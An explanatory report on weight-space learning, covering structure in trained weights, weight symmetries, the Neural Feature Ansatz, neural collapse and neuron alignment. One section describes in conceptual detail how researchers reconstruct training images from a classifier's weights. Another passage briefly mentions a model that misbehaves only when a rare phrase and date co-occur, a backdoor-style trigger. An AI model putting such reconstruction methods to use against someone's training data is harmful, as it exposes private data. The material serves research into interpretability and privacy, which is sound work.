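# Do neural network weights carry learnable structure from their data and task, and can that structure be read?

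## What does it mean for weights to have structure?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes an input, such as the pixels of an image or a stretch of text, and produces an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. In between, layers of simple units called neurons multiply, add and pass on the result. Most of the weights set how strongly one neuron affects the next, and the rest, called biases, shift a neuron's input up or down. Engineers choose the architecture, which is the plan of layers and connections, and training then sets the weights.

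Training usually starts from random initialisation, in which a program sets the weights to random numbers. The network computes nothing useful at this point. The training objective, or loss, is a formula that scores how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. An optimiser is an algorithm that adjusts the weights slightly in a direction that should lower the loss, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment during training. Instead of starting from random weights, many people take a network that someone else has already trained, called the base model, and train it further on their own data. This is called fine-tuning.

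A network's weights, written as one long list in a fixed order, form a vector. *Classifying the classifier* (Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues, 2020) builds this list layer by layer, with each layer's connection weights followed by its biases. Each possible setting of the list is one point in weight space, so a network with 5,000 weights, which is tiny, is a point in 5,000 dimensions. A training run traces a path through this space, and checkpoints are points along the path. Trained networks might be scattered with no usable pattern, or their positions might follow regularities that another program could learn.

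### Structure as a departure from chance

In this report, weights have structure if they show a regularity that would be absent from the same number of random values with the same typical magnitude. The regularity can appear within one network, such as when a layer's weights align with patterns in its inputs. It can also appear only across a collection of networks, such as when those trained on digits occupy a different region of weight space from those trained on photographs.

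For a single layer, random matrix theory makes the comparison with chance exact. A layer's connection weights form a matrix, and the matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches its input in different directions. For a large matrix with m rows and n columns whose entries are independent random draws with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts that the singular values fall between σ√n·|1 − √(m/n)| and σ√n·(1 + √(m/n)). For a square matrix with 1,024 rows and σ = 0.02, the upper edge is 1.28. A singular value of 5 in a trained matrix with the same size and standard deviation is very hard to attribute to chance.

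*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) made this comparison on three language models, BERT, Pythia and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Matrices at random initialisation follow the law. After training, the query matrices, which help determine which other words the model draws on at each position, had singular values well outside the predicted range, while the matrices that process the output of that step stayed close to it. When the models processed ordinary English text, the directions with outlying singular values overlapped strongly with the main directions in which the layer's inputs varied, and directions inside the random range mostly did not. In Pythia, the overlap was absent at the start of training and clear after 1,000 updates. Random draws would not produce this overlap, but it reflects the text only indirectly, because the inputs to a middle layer have already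 passed through the earlier layers.

How much of a network is structured in this sense is less settled. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) reported that most singular values of trained networks look random and that only the largest deviate. The later study by the same group also found learned information among the smallest values, which it tied to the late phase of training and to fine-tuning. Even a matrix whose singular values all look random may still contain learned structure, because singular values don't capture everything a network learns in training. For example, reversing the order of a matrix's rows leaves every singular value unchanged, but it usually wrecks the network if the next layer stays the same.

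### Four places it could come from

In *Hyper-Representations*, a doctoral thesis on learning from collections of networks, Schürholt (2024) writes training as W* = argmin L(W, D, A, λ). Here W* is the set of weights that minimizes the loss L, given a dataset D, an architecture A and training settings λ. Everything on the right-hand side has some order, and Schürholt argues that the weights must reflect it. The formula leaves out chance, which Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) include in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* by treating training as a procedure with a random seed, the number that determines the initial draws and the order of the examples. The weights are fully determined only when the seed is fixed along with everything else, so the same dataset, architecture and settings can produce many different weight vectors.

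That gives four possible sources of structure:

- The architecture determines how long the list is and which weights multiply which. In a convolutional network, which slides the same small filter across every part of an image, it also forces distant parts of the image to share weights.
- The data supply the patterns worth detecting. Filters in the first layer of an image network respond to edges and simple textures, so their values depend on what kinds of edge the training images contain.
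- The objective determines which patterns pay. A network that must name the object in a photograph and a network that must match two altered copies of the same photograph see the same pixels and receive different corrections.
- The random start and the training recipe (optimiser, learning rate, number of steps, seed) determine where the path begins and how it moves.

Training settings such as the optimiser also leave traces in the weights, and these can be mistaken for traces of the data or task. Suppose one laboratory trains all the cat detectors with one optimiser and another trains all the dog detectors with a different one. A program that recognises optimisers will then appear to tell cat detectors from dog detectors. This is a realistic worry, because Eilertsen and colleagues found that the initialisation method was easier to recover from a short sequence of consecutive weights than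 the training dataset was. They chose the dataset, optimiser and other settings at random for each network so that these would not be correlated.

### Different weights, same function

Comparing networks by their weights runs into a difficulty that two neurons are enough to show. Let relu(z) equal z when z is positive and 0 otherwise; this is among the commonest functions for a neuron to apply. Consider the network

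f(x) = a₁·relu(w₁x) + a₂·relu(w₂x)

with weights (w₁, w₂, a₁, a₂) = (1, −1, 1, −1). Written out, that is relu(x) − relu(−x). For x = 3 it gives 3 − 0 = 3, and for x = −3 it gives 0 − 3 = −3. The network computes f(x) = x.

Swapping the two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list to (−1, 1, −1, 1). The function becomes −relu(−x) + relu(x), which is still x. The two networks are 4 units apart in weight space. Their average, (0, 0, 0, 0), is only 2 units from each, but that network outputs 0 for every input. So a network can be closer in weight space to one that computes a different function than to one that computes the same function.

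A weight symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's function the same. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues many kinds. Besides the symmetry from reordering neurons, relu networks have a scaling symmetry. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c doesn't change the function, because relu(cz) = c·relu(z).

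A hidden layer of n neurons can be ordered in n! ways without changing the function the network computes. The small image networks of Unterthiner and colleagues have three layers of 16 filters each, so the weights for the same function can be arranged in (16!)³, or about 9 × 10³⁹, ways. Unless this is accounted for, the distance between two weight vectors, or their average, can mean very little. Researchers have several remedies, including reordering one network's neurons to match another's and building programs that ignore the order.

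Symmetry is a property of weight space, so a network with random weights has just as many equivalent rearrangements as a trained one. Symmetry therefore does not count as structure in the sense defined above, although surveys of the field often discuss the two together. It makes the structure that training put there harder to find.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

The claim that weights have learnable structure can mean three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

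The most modest claim is that one can predict a property of a network, such as its accuracy or its training dataset, from its weights. The test is to make the prediction for networks that were not used to train the predictor. Unterthiner and colleagues held back about half of their networks and used them only once, for the final score. They also trained just one network per combination of settings. An earlier collection by other researchers had three networks per combination, differing only in their seed, and these could be divided between the training and test sets. The quantity to be predicted varied about a hundred times less among the three than across the whole collection, so a predictor could have scored well by matching a test network to a training network with the same settings.

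A stronger claim is that a program can generate new weights that work. Running the generated network on its task shows whether it works. Testing whether it is new requires comparing it with the networks the generator learned from. As in the two-neuron example, a copy with its neurons swapped is far from the original in weight space but is still a copy. A fair check therefore has to line up the neurons first or compare what the networks compute, and it also has to look for blends of several originals. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, note that generation in this field often resembles recombining learned components more than making anything from scratch.

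The most demanding claim is that a person can look at the weights, state what the network computes, and be right about its behaviour. For the two-neuron network, the statement would be "it returns its input", which predicts an output of 7 for an input of 7. A fuller account also correctly predicts the effects of altering the network. For example, deleting the second neuron should make the output 0 for every negative input and leave it correct for positive ones. Such predictions must hold for inputs and alterations that were not used to form the statement, preferably ones that a sceptic picked.

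*Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) shows that a network's task can be predicted from its weights without understanding how those weights perform it. Atkinson took a small image classifier, reset about 400,000 of its 1.2 million weights to random values, and retrained it to recognise one category of photograph out of a thousand. He did this 60,000 times with randomly chosen categories. He then trained a metanetwork, a network that takes another network's weights as input, to predict the category. Its first guess was right for 71.3 per cent of the networks in the validation set, compared with 0.1 per cent by chance. Atkinson also tested it on networks whose neurons he had shuffled without moving the associated weights to match, which scrambles what a network computes but nearly preserves the overall statistics of each layer. The metanetwork did worse as more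 layers were shuffled, but with one layer shuffled it was still far above chance. Some of its accuracy therefore came from features of the weights that remain after the network's function is scrambled, though the drop suggests that it also used more than layer statistics.

### How weights became data

Researchers long treated trained weights mostly as an end product, to be used and perhaps compressed. That changed in 2020 with two large collections of small image networks. Eilertsen and colleagues trained 16,000 networks with randomly varied settings, saved each at 20 points in training (320,000 checkpoints in all), and tried to recover the settings from the weights. Unterthiner and colleagues trained 120,000 networks of one fixed architecture on four image datasets and tried to predict each network's accuracy from its weights. Both groups succeeded well enough for others to follow.

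Such a collection is now called a model zoo. From 2021 Schürholt and co-workers trained networks to compress the members of a zoo into short summaries, and a year later they sampled new weights from those summaries. Other groups designed metanetworks that account for the reordering of neurons, or generated weights with diffusion methods borrowed from image generators. By March 2026 there was enough work for a survey, in which Han and colleagues divide the field into understanding weight space, representing weights and generating them. *WeightCLIP* (July 2026), which uses information about datasets to organise representations of weights, also describes a broad field covering both analysis and generation. The abstract of *Weight Space Learning*, an invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gives the plainest statement of the working hypothesis that trained networks occupy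 lower-dimensional structures within weight space. The talk also describes a move from purpose-built zoos to models that people have uploaded to public hubs.

That move is incomplete. One zoo in the survey's table holds more than 1.7 million networks, but they are three-layer image classifiers with some weights pruned. Another holds more than 1.4 million very small networks, each of which stores a single image in its weights, so the weights contain a trace of the data by design. The table has one zoo of fully trained transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. It contains ten small vision models and 240 fine-tuned variants.

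Researchers usually find out what a model will do by running it on test inputs, but as Schürholt points out, this reveals only what the test data happen to contain. A model that misbehaves only when an unusual phrase appears together with a particular date will pass every test that lacks the combination. The weights, together with the architecture, determine the network's response to every possible input, and they stay the same while someone examines them. Atkinson makes this case for studying weights alongside methods that observe a network as it runs, since those methods also depend on a choice of data and can miss what he calls "unknown unknowns". The papers he knew of at the end of 2024 all used a medium-sized network to examine a small or tiny one, and he did not know whether a smaller network could examine a larger one.

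## Why would training leave traces of the data and the task in the weights?

Training changes the weights by repeatedly applying one rule that directly uses the training examples, so there is reason to expect traces of the data in a trained network. It is much less obvious how easy those traces should be to read, or whether anyone could recover the data from them.

### How one update is built

Consider a single layer. It receives a list of numbers h, multiplies it by its weight matrix W and passes on the result, z = Wh. In the first layer, h is the training example itself, and in later layers it is whatever the earlier layers have turned the example into. The weight in row i and column j connects input j to output i. Raising it slightly raises zᵢ by that amount times hⱼ and leaves the other outputs alone, so the chain rule gives

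∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂L/∂zᵢ) · hⱼ

where L is the loss. The factor ∂L/∂zᵢ is the error signal for output i, the rate at which the loss would rise if that output rose. If δ is the list of all the error signals, the derivatives for the whole matrix form the outer product δhᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is δᵢ times hⱼ.

For an input h = (1, 2, 0) and an error signal δ = (0.5, −1), the outer product has the rows (0.5, 1, 0) and (−1, −2, 0), and both rows are multiples of the input. Gradient descent multiplies this matrix by a small learning rate η and subtracts it from W. Over a whole run the subtractions accumulate, as Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Reference Matters*, write out for fine-tuned models:

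W_end = W_start − η · Σ δhᵀ

The sum has one term for every example at every step. The inputs determine the directions in which the rows of W can move. The error signals, which depend on the objective, determine how far each row moves along those directions and whether it moves forward or backward.

This restriction is tight in the first layer, where the inputs are the training examples and never change. For example, a first layer of 1,000 neurons trained on 50 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels has about three million weights, yet every row of the total change is a weighted sum of the same 50 images. Later layers are less restricted because their inputs change as the earlier layers learn. If two datasets produce similar inputs to a layer, the changes to that layer will tend to share directions, which is one possible reason networks trained on different tasks might have weight directions in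 common.

The formula also implies that training does not change how the layer responds to a direction v that is at right angles to every input the layer received during training, because hᵀv is 0 each time. For example, if the top-left pixel is 0 in every training image, the weights leading out of that pixel never receive an update and keep their random starting values.

Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, which gradually removes the residue of the random starting weights. If the fraction is one in ten thousand, about 37 per cent of the residue remains after 10,000 steps and less than 0.01 per cent after 100,000. How much of a trained matrix is leftover randomness therefore depends on the training recipe.

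The argument is exact for plain gradient descent, with or without momentum. Adam, a common optimiser, rescales each weight's update separately, so the rows can move outside the span of the inputs. Even with Adam, the weights from a pixel that is always 0 don't change, because their gradient is zero and rescaling it still gives zero.

### Different data, same weights

A model with two weights shows how little this implies about recovering the data. Suppose the model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, starts with both weights at 0, and is trained to minimise half the squared error on two examples: input (1, 0) with target 2, and input (0, 1) with target 1. The first example fixes w₁ at 2 and the second fixes w₂ at 1, so training ends with weights (2, 1).

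If we now train the same model on the single input (2, 1) with target 5, every update is a multiple of (2, 1), so the weights can only move along one line. With a learning rate of 0.1, they go from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5), then to (1.5, 0.75), and each step halves the remaining distance to (2, 1). The two datasets share no examples and differ in size, but they give identical weights. Infinitely many other datasets also give these weights, including any whose targets equal 2x₁ + x₂ and whose inputs point in more than one direction.

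The starting weights can also obscure the trace of the data. If training on the single example begins at (1, −2), which is at right angles to (2, 1), it ends at (3, −1). That model also predicts 5 exactly, but the (1, −2) part of its weights comes from the starting point, not the data. With weight decay of strength 0.1, training ends at roughly (1.96, 0.98) from any starting point.

The data shape the weights, but not in a way that lets the weights uniquely identify the data. Eilertsen and colleagues could still predict a network's training dataset because their predictor only had to choose among a few known datasets, which is far easier than reconstructing an unknown one.

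Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, build on the general version of the weight-decay case. Suppose that training minimises the average loss over n examples plus weight decay of strength λ, and that it has reached a point where the gradient is zero. The pull of the examples must then exactly balance the decay, and rearranging that balance gives

W = −(1/nλ) · Σ δᵢhᵢᵀ

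with one term per training example. The start has dropped out of the equation, and the entire matrix is a weighted sum of the inputs it receives. (The start can still matter, because a deep network may have many such balance points and the start affects which one training reaches.) Boix-Adsera and colleagues tested the version of this identity obtained by multiplying both sides by Wᵀ, on relu networks with five hidden layers trained on small images. On photographs, the two sides agreed poorly for most of training and then almost perfectly near the end. It is a statement about finished networks, and many networks in practical use stop training well short of a zero gradient.

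### Which features the weights favour

These sums show what goes into a trained layer, but not much about what the result looks like. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) proposed a simpler description in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, now known as the Neural Feature Ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer). The work appeared in *Science* in 2024.

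The ansatz compares two square matrices, each with one row and one column per input feature. For the first layer of an image network, the features are pixels. One matrix is the Gram matrix WᵀW, which is computed from the weights alone. Its diagonal entry for a pixel is the sum of the squared weights leading out of that pixel, which measures how strongly the pixel feeds into the layer.

The other is the average gradient outer product. For each training example xᵢ, one computes the gradient ∇f(xᵢ), which lists how much the network's output f would change if each pixel changed slightly. One then multiplies the gradient by its own transpose and averages over the n examples. The diagonal entry for a pixel is its average squared influence on the output. According to the ansatz, in a trained network

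WᵀW ∝ ( (1/n) · Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ )^α

for some positive power α. In words, the layer's weights are large on the features to which the output is most sensitive. For a later layer, the layer's own inputs take the place of the pixels. The 2022 version used plain proportionality (α = 1), and later work mostly uses α = 1/2.

The two matrices must agree to some extent because the gradient passes through W on its way back to the pixels. If all the weights from a pixel are zero, the output cannot depend on that pixel, and both matrices have zeros there. The ansatz is that they match much more closely than this requires. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 classification tasks with tabular data, and the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. On four face-classification tasks, such as detecting a smile or a necktie, the correlation in the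 first layer was between 0.97 and 0.998. In the tabular experiments, they started the first layer near zero and subtracted the starting weights before computing the Gram matrix, so the tabular correlations describe the change that training made, which is cleaner than the raw weights.

They trained one network on 40,000 photographs of faces to detect lipstick, and it was right on 90.79 per cent of test images. The diagonal of the first layer's Gram matrix was largest around the eyes, not around the lips as one would expect, and the average gradient outer product showed the same pattern. Replacing the lips in every test image with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.66 points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22 points. Presumably people who wear lipstick in these photographs often wear eye make-up as well, and the network used that correlation.

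Here a quirk of the dataset was visible in the weights, and an intervention on the test images confirmed it. But the first layer is easy to read because its features are pixels, which a person can look at. A middle layer's Gram matrix is harder to read because its features are not directly viewable as images.

Shin and colleagues partly explain why a Gram matrix should record what a network has learned. To first order in the learning rate, each gradient step changes WᵀW by −2η times the symmetric part of the outer product of the loss gradient at the layer's inputs and the inputs. In *Feature Learning as Alignment*, Beaglehole et al. (2024) trace the ansatz to a "centered" correlation, which uses the weights minus their starting values, and describe its early development using simple statistics of the inputs and labels.

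The ansatz is approximate. The similarity is typically high but below 1, and *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) notes that it depends on the initialisation, architecture, dataset and training procedure.

Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved an exact version for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by L weight matrices in a row with no relu in between. The correct power, α = 1/L, depends on the depth. In the simplest case, each layer has one weight, and all the weights equal w. The output is wᴸx, and its gradient with respect to x is wᴸ. The squared gradient is w²ᴸ, and its L-th root is w², the Gram matrix of the first layer. The proof requires the layers to start "balanced", a matrix version of having equal weights. If they don't, weight decay removes the imbalance exponentially fast, and the formula holds in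 the limit.

The ansatz can fail for a relu network even when the network makes no errors. Tansley and colleagues take the function relu(x₁) + relu(x₂), with inputs spread evenly over a square centred on zero. A network of two neurons, each connected to one input with weight 1, computes it perfectly. Its Gram matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each neuron is active on half of the square, and both are active together on a quarter of it, so the average gradient outer product has rows (1/2, 1/4) and (1/4, 1/2). No positive power of that matrix is proportional to the Gram matrix.

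The paper then adds a third neuron with incoming weights (1, 1) and an outgoing weight of 0. This neuron contributes nothing to the output, but the Gram matrix now has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the ansatz holds exactly with α = 1. Many networks compute the same function, so whether the ansatz holds also depends on which one training finds.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues constructed a task on which training itself produces weights whose Gram matrix does not match the average gradient outer product. The target was 0.02·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and all but about one in 100,000 training inputs were the same point, (1, 1, 0, 0). At that point the output is sensitive only to x₁ and x₂, so these two features dominate the average gradient outer product. But the network also has to fit the rare inputs, on which the x₃x₄ term is fifty times as strong, and computing a stronger term takes larger weights. The Gram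 matrix was therefore mostly about x₃ and x₄. The cosine similarity between the two matrices was below 0.068, where 1 would be a perfect match, while the formula with one term per example reached 0.994. The example is contrived, but it shows that the largest weights can reflect inputs that almost never occurred rather than what was common in the data.

The two formulas perform similarly on ordinary data. Boix-Adsera and colleagues used each as a learning rule for a kernel machine, a classical method that predicts from similarities between examples and normally learns no features. Across 120 tabular datasets, average accuracy was 83.71 per cent without feature learning, 85.10 per cent with the ansatz and 85.22 per cent with their formula.

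Another of Tansley and colleagues' experiments shows a cleaner trace of the task. They trained relu networks of two to five layers on samples from made-up functions of 20 inputs that vary along only five directions and are constant along the other 15. After training, the singular values of the first layer reflected this small number of directions, more accurately with 8,192 examples than with 2,048. The random starting weights had no such pattern, so the first layer acquired information about the task's dimension during training.

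### The mark of the objective in the last layer

A classifier's last layer holds one weight vector per class. The network scores each class by taking the dot product of that vector with the final features, and chooses the class with the highest score. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse During the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training* (2020), Papyan, Han and Donoho kept training image classifiers long after the networks got every training example right. The features of all the examples in a class converged on that class's average. The class averages, measured from the overall average, lined up with the class weight vectors, and both sets spread out as evenly as possible.

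Under neural collapse, every pair of class vectors has the lowest cosine that all pairs can share. To find it, take K vectors of length 1, where every pair has the same cosine c. The squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c, since each vector contributes 1 and each ordered pair contributes c. A squared length cannot be negative, so c is at least −1/(K − 1), and it equals that value exactly when the vectors add up to zero. Two class vectors therefore point in opposite directions, three are 120 degrees apart, and ten are about 96 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.11.

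This pattern comes from the objective and contains almost no information about the images. A network that classifies ten kinds of digit and one that classifies ten kinds of animal should end up with the same angles. Someone who knows only the angles could infer that the network was trained for a long time to distinguish ten classes, but not what the classes were.

With many classes, the trace is also hard to detect in any one pair of vectors. For 1,000 classes the cosine is −0.001, whereas random vectors of 512 numbers typically have cosines of about ±0.04. Detecting the trace would require examining the vectors together, for instance by checking whether they add up to nearly zero.

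The even spread requires equal numbers of training examples in each class, at least K − 1 features in the last layer to hold the arrangement, and a network flexible enough, and trained long enough, to fit all its training labels. When class sizes differ, the angles become unequal. Fang, He and colleagues showed in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) that if the imbalance is severe enough, the vectors of the rare classes can merge into one direction.

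Language models usually break all of these conditions. Treated as a classifier, a language model has one class per vocabulary item. Some items are far more frequent than others, and there are usually more items than features. The same words can also have different continuations, so no model can predict every next word correctly.

Related patterns can appear before the last layer, and *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) uses the matrix from the Neural Feature Ansatz to explain them.

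### Recovering training images

For one class of networks, theory ties the weights to individual training examples closely enough that researchers have reconstructed recognisable training images from them. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2022) starts from a theorem by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky. It applies to ReLU networks that classify inputs as y = 1 or y = −1 by the sign of the output Φ(θ; x), where θ is the full weight vector. The network must be homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its weights by a positive number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. In practice this rules out skip connections and most biases.

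Once such a network classifies every example correctly, training with the usual logistic loss can lower the loss further only by making the outputs larger. The weights grow without limit, but their direction settles down. The theorem, which assumes infinitely small training steps, describes where it settles. After rescaling, the weights satisfy the first-order conditions, or KKT conditions, for the following maximum-margin problem: find the smallest weights for which yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) is at least 1 on every example. Those conditions include

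θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

where ∇ now means the gradient with respect to the weights and no λᵢ is negative. The coefficient λᵢ is zero unless example i lies on the margin, where yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) equals exactly 1. The finished weights are thus a weighted sum of gradients at the examples closest to the decision boundary. The other examples drop out.

For a linear classifier the gradient is x, and the conditions are easy to check by hand. Suppose the training points are (1, 0) with label 1, (−1, 0) with label −1, and (3, 1) with label 1. The smallest weights that satisfy the constraints are (1, 0). The first two points lie on the margin, and the third scores 3. Moving the third point to (5, −2) leaves the weights unchanged, so their final direction does not reveal where that point was.

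Haim and colleagues use the equation to search for training images. They start with random-noise images, assign each of the two labels to half of them, and give each image a coefficient. They then adjust the pixels and coefficients so that the weighted sum of gradients matches the network's trained weights as closely as possible, with penalties for negative coefficients and impossible pixel values. The attack requires the architecture and the trained weights, but not the starting weights or any training images.

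The main networks had two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and learned from 500 images. One separated animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs, and another separated odd from even handwritten digits. The photograph network has about 4.07 million weights, each giving one equation, while its 500 training images contain about 1.54 million unknown pixel values. Having more equations than unknowns is the intuitive reason to think the images can be recovered.

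The search recovered close likenesses of training images, and Haim and colleagues show the best 45 from each network beside the originals. The networks were working classifiers, with test accuracies of 77.6 per cent on photographs and 88.0 per cent on digits. Their training conditions suited the theory. They trained for a million passes over the data, until the loss was below one millionth. The first layer started with random values of around 0.0001, which were presumably small enough to interfere little with the reconstruction.

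In *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023) counted how many training images could be reconstructed well, which they defined as scoring at least 0.4 on a standard measure of image similarity. They reconstructed 40 images this well from a two-class network trained on 500 photographs, and 101 from a ten-class network trained on the same number. Their explanation is that having more classes puts more examples on the margin. However, the ten-class result comes from a weak classifier, which was only 32 per cent accurate on test images.

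Counts like these also rely on the original images, because the researchers match each training image to its nearest candidate. An outsider without the training set would have to decide which candidates matched real training images.

Buzaglo and colleagues also removed the need for the margin theorem. Once training with weight decay has converged, the decay balances the gradient from the data, which makes the weights a sum of gradients at the training examples. This holds for other losses too, including regression losses. Certain amounts of weight decay increased the number and quality of the reconstructions and allowed recovery from a convolutional network. They also recovered examples from a network trained on 5,000 images. In *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026), reconstruction of 100 data points improved with network width, as the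 count of equations would suggest.

Other datasets can satisfy the same equation, so it is still unclear in general why the search should find the true images. In the linear example, the weights (1, 0) also fit a training set of (1, 5) and (1, −5), both with label 1 and coefficient 1/2. Knowing that every coordinate lies between −1 and 1 would exclude that set, but not the pair (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). *Data Reconstruction* (2026) points out that the theory is incomplete and that the true examples may not be identifiable when little is known about the data in advance. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025), another theoretical study, notes that the attack can target only examples on the margin.

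*ImpMIA* (2025) reports that this family of attacks is limited in practice to a few thousand training examples and mostly to simple, fully connected networks, even after an extension to transfer learning, in which a new classifier builds on a pretrained model. *ImpMIA* instead uses the margin conditions for the easier task of identifying likely training examples in a pool of candidates. It looks for the candidates that best satisfy the conditions, since those are likely to have been in the training set.

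A large language model gives far fewer equations than unknowns, because it has billions of weights but learns from trillions of words. Its training also normally stops long before the loss reaches zero. Attempts to extract text from fine-tuned models have less to recover, because they can work with the difference between the fine-tuned weights and the base model's.

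## How can weights be compared when many weight vectors compute the same function?

Two networks trained on the same photographs may both learn to detect a vertical edge, one in neuron 3 and the other in neuron 412. The order of neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary, so nothing in training makes the detector appear at the same position in both networks. Comparing their weight vectors entry by entry then pairs unrelated weights.

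### The symmetries

A permutation matrix has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, and multiplying a list by it reorders the list. Suppose that a layer has weight matrix W and biases b, that P reorders the neurons of this layer, and that Q reorders the neurons of the layer before it. The reordered network has

W′ = P W Qᵀ and b′ = P b

Each row of W holds the weights into one neuron, and P reorders the rows. Qᵀ reorders the columns to match the previous layer's new order, so each weight still multiplies the same input. The network's inputs and outputs keep their order because pixels and class labels have fixed meanings. The function stays the same because Qᵀ cancels Q and because relu acts on each neuron separately, so reordering before or after relu gives the same result. The swap in the two-neuron example is the smallest case of this reordering.

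A network with two hidden layers of three neurons each has 3! × 3! = 36 equivalent orderings of its neurons. A network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons each has (512!)³, a number with about 3,500 digits. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) reports 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet50, a standard image network.

Training does produce these copies. *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (Piven, Eitan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual random initialisation makes every ordering of a layer's neurons equally likely, and that gradient descent and Adam treat all the neurons in a layer alike. Reordering the starting weights therefore reorders the final weights in the same way. Networks in a model zoo trained from separate seeds have their neurons in arbitrary orders, while models fine-tuned from one base model all start from the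 same order.

The scaling symmetry of relu networks adds infinitely many more copies, since the factor c can be any positive number. Weight decay removes much of this freedom. If a neuron's incoming weights have length 4 and its outgoing weights have length 1, the sum of squares is 16 + 1 = 17. Halving the first and doubling the second doesn't change the function but lowers the sum to 4 + 4 = 8, so weight decay favours the balanced version. Weight decay doesn't favour any order of the neurons, because reordering them doesn't change the sum of squares. Networks that use tanh instead of relu have a sign symmetry. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the sign of a neuron's bias and of every weight into and out of it doesn't change the function.

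Transformers have a larger family of symmetries. An attention head computes how strongly one position in a text draws on another. For positions described by the vectors x and y, the score is xᵀW_QᵀW_K y, where W_Q is the query matrix and W_K is the key matrix. The score depends on these matrices only through the product W_QᵀW_K, so for any invertible matrix M, we can replace W_Q with M W_Q and W_K with (Mᵀ)⁻¹W_K without changing it. In a head of 64 dimensions, M has 4,096 freely chosen entries. Many recent language models restrict M because they rotate the queries and keys according to their position before comparing them. The matrices that carry information out of the head have a similar freedom, and we can also reorder the heads.

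LoRA adapters, which store a weight difference as a product BA of two thin matrices, have the same kind of symmetry, because (BM)(M⁻¹A) = BA for any invertible matrix M. For example, B = (2, 4)ᵀ with A = (3, 1) and B = (1, 2)ᵀ with A = (6, 2) both give the matrix with rows (6, 2) and (12, 4). Multiplying the factors together removes the ambiguity but takes more memory. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 8, storing the product takes nearly 17 million numbers instead of 65,536.

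### Aligning one network to another

One remedy is to pick a reference network and reorder the neurons of the others to match it. Suppose network A has two hidden neurons with incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and network B has two with (0.1, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.2). Pairing the neurons in their given order gives dot products of 0.1 and 0.2, a total of 0.3. Swapping B's neurons gives 0.8 and 0.9, a total of 1.7, so the swapped order is the better match. Finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total is the linear assignment problem, and fast exact algorithms for it have existed for decades.

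Deeper networks are harder because the layers interact. How well two neurons in the second layer match depends on the order chosen for the first. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best orders for all the layers together is NP-hard when there are more than two weight matrices, so nobody expects a fast exact method. Their weight-matching algorithm settles for an approximation:

1. Start with B's neurons in their existing order.
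2. Pick one hidden layer and hold the order of the others fixed. Score every pair of neurons, one from A and one from B, by the dot product of their incoming weights plus the dot product of their outgoing weights.
3. Solve the assignment problem for that layer and reorder B's neurons accordingly.
4. Repeat for the other layers, in random order, until nothing changes.

No step can lower the overall similarity, so the procedure stops, though not necessarily at the best answer. It needs no training data. On one 2017-era graphics processor it took 3 seconds for a network with three layers of 512 neurons and 33 seconds for a ResNet50. Ainsworth and colleagues also shuffled a network's neurons and used the algorithm to undo the shuffle, which worked exactly in the handful of cases they tried.

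### Do separately trained networks match?

Undoing a shuffle is an easy test because a perfect match exists. Two networks trained from different random starts may have no good match. In 2021, Entezari and co-workers conjectured that most networks found by stochastic gradient descent do have such a match, meaning their neurons can be reordered so that every network on the straight line between any two of them in weight space performs about as well. This property is called linear mode connectivity.

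The usual measure is the loss barrier, which is the highest loss among all mixtures of A's and B's weights, minus the average loss of A and B. If both have a loss of 0.1 and the worst mixture has a loss of 0.9, the barrier is 0.8. If the barrier is zero, no mixture has a higher loss than the average loss of A and B.

Entezari and co-workers supported the conjecture with statistical evidence that the barriers between separately trained networks resemble those between a network and a shuffled copy of itself. Ainsworth and colleagues object that this would also be true if every pair of networks had a barrier that no reordering could remove. In their 2021 paper, Entezari and co-workers showed connectivity directly only for networks with one hidden layer trained on handwritten digits, and their search method ran for days but lowered the barriers only modestly.

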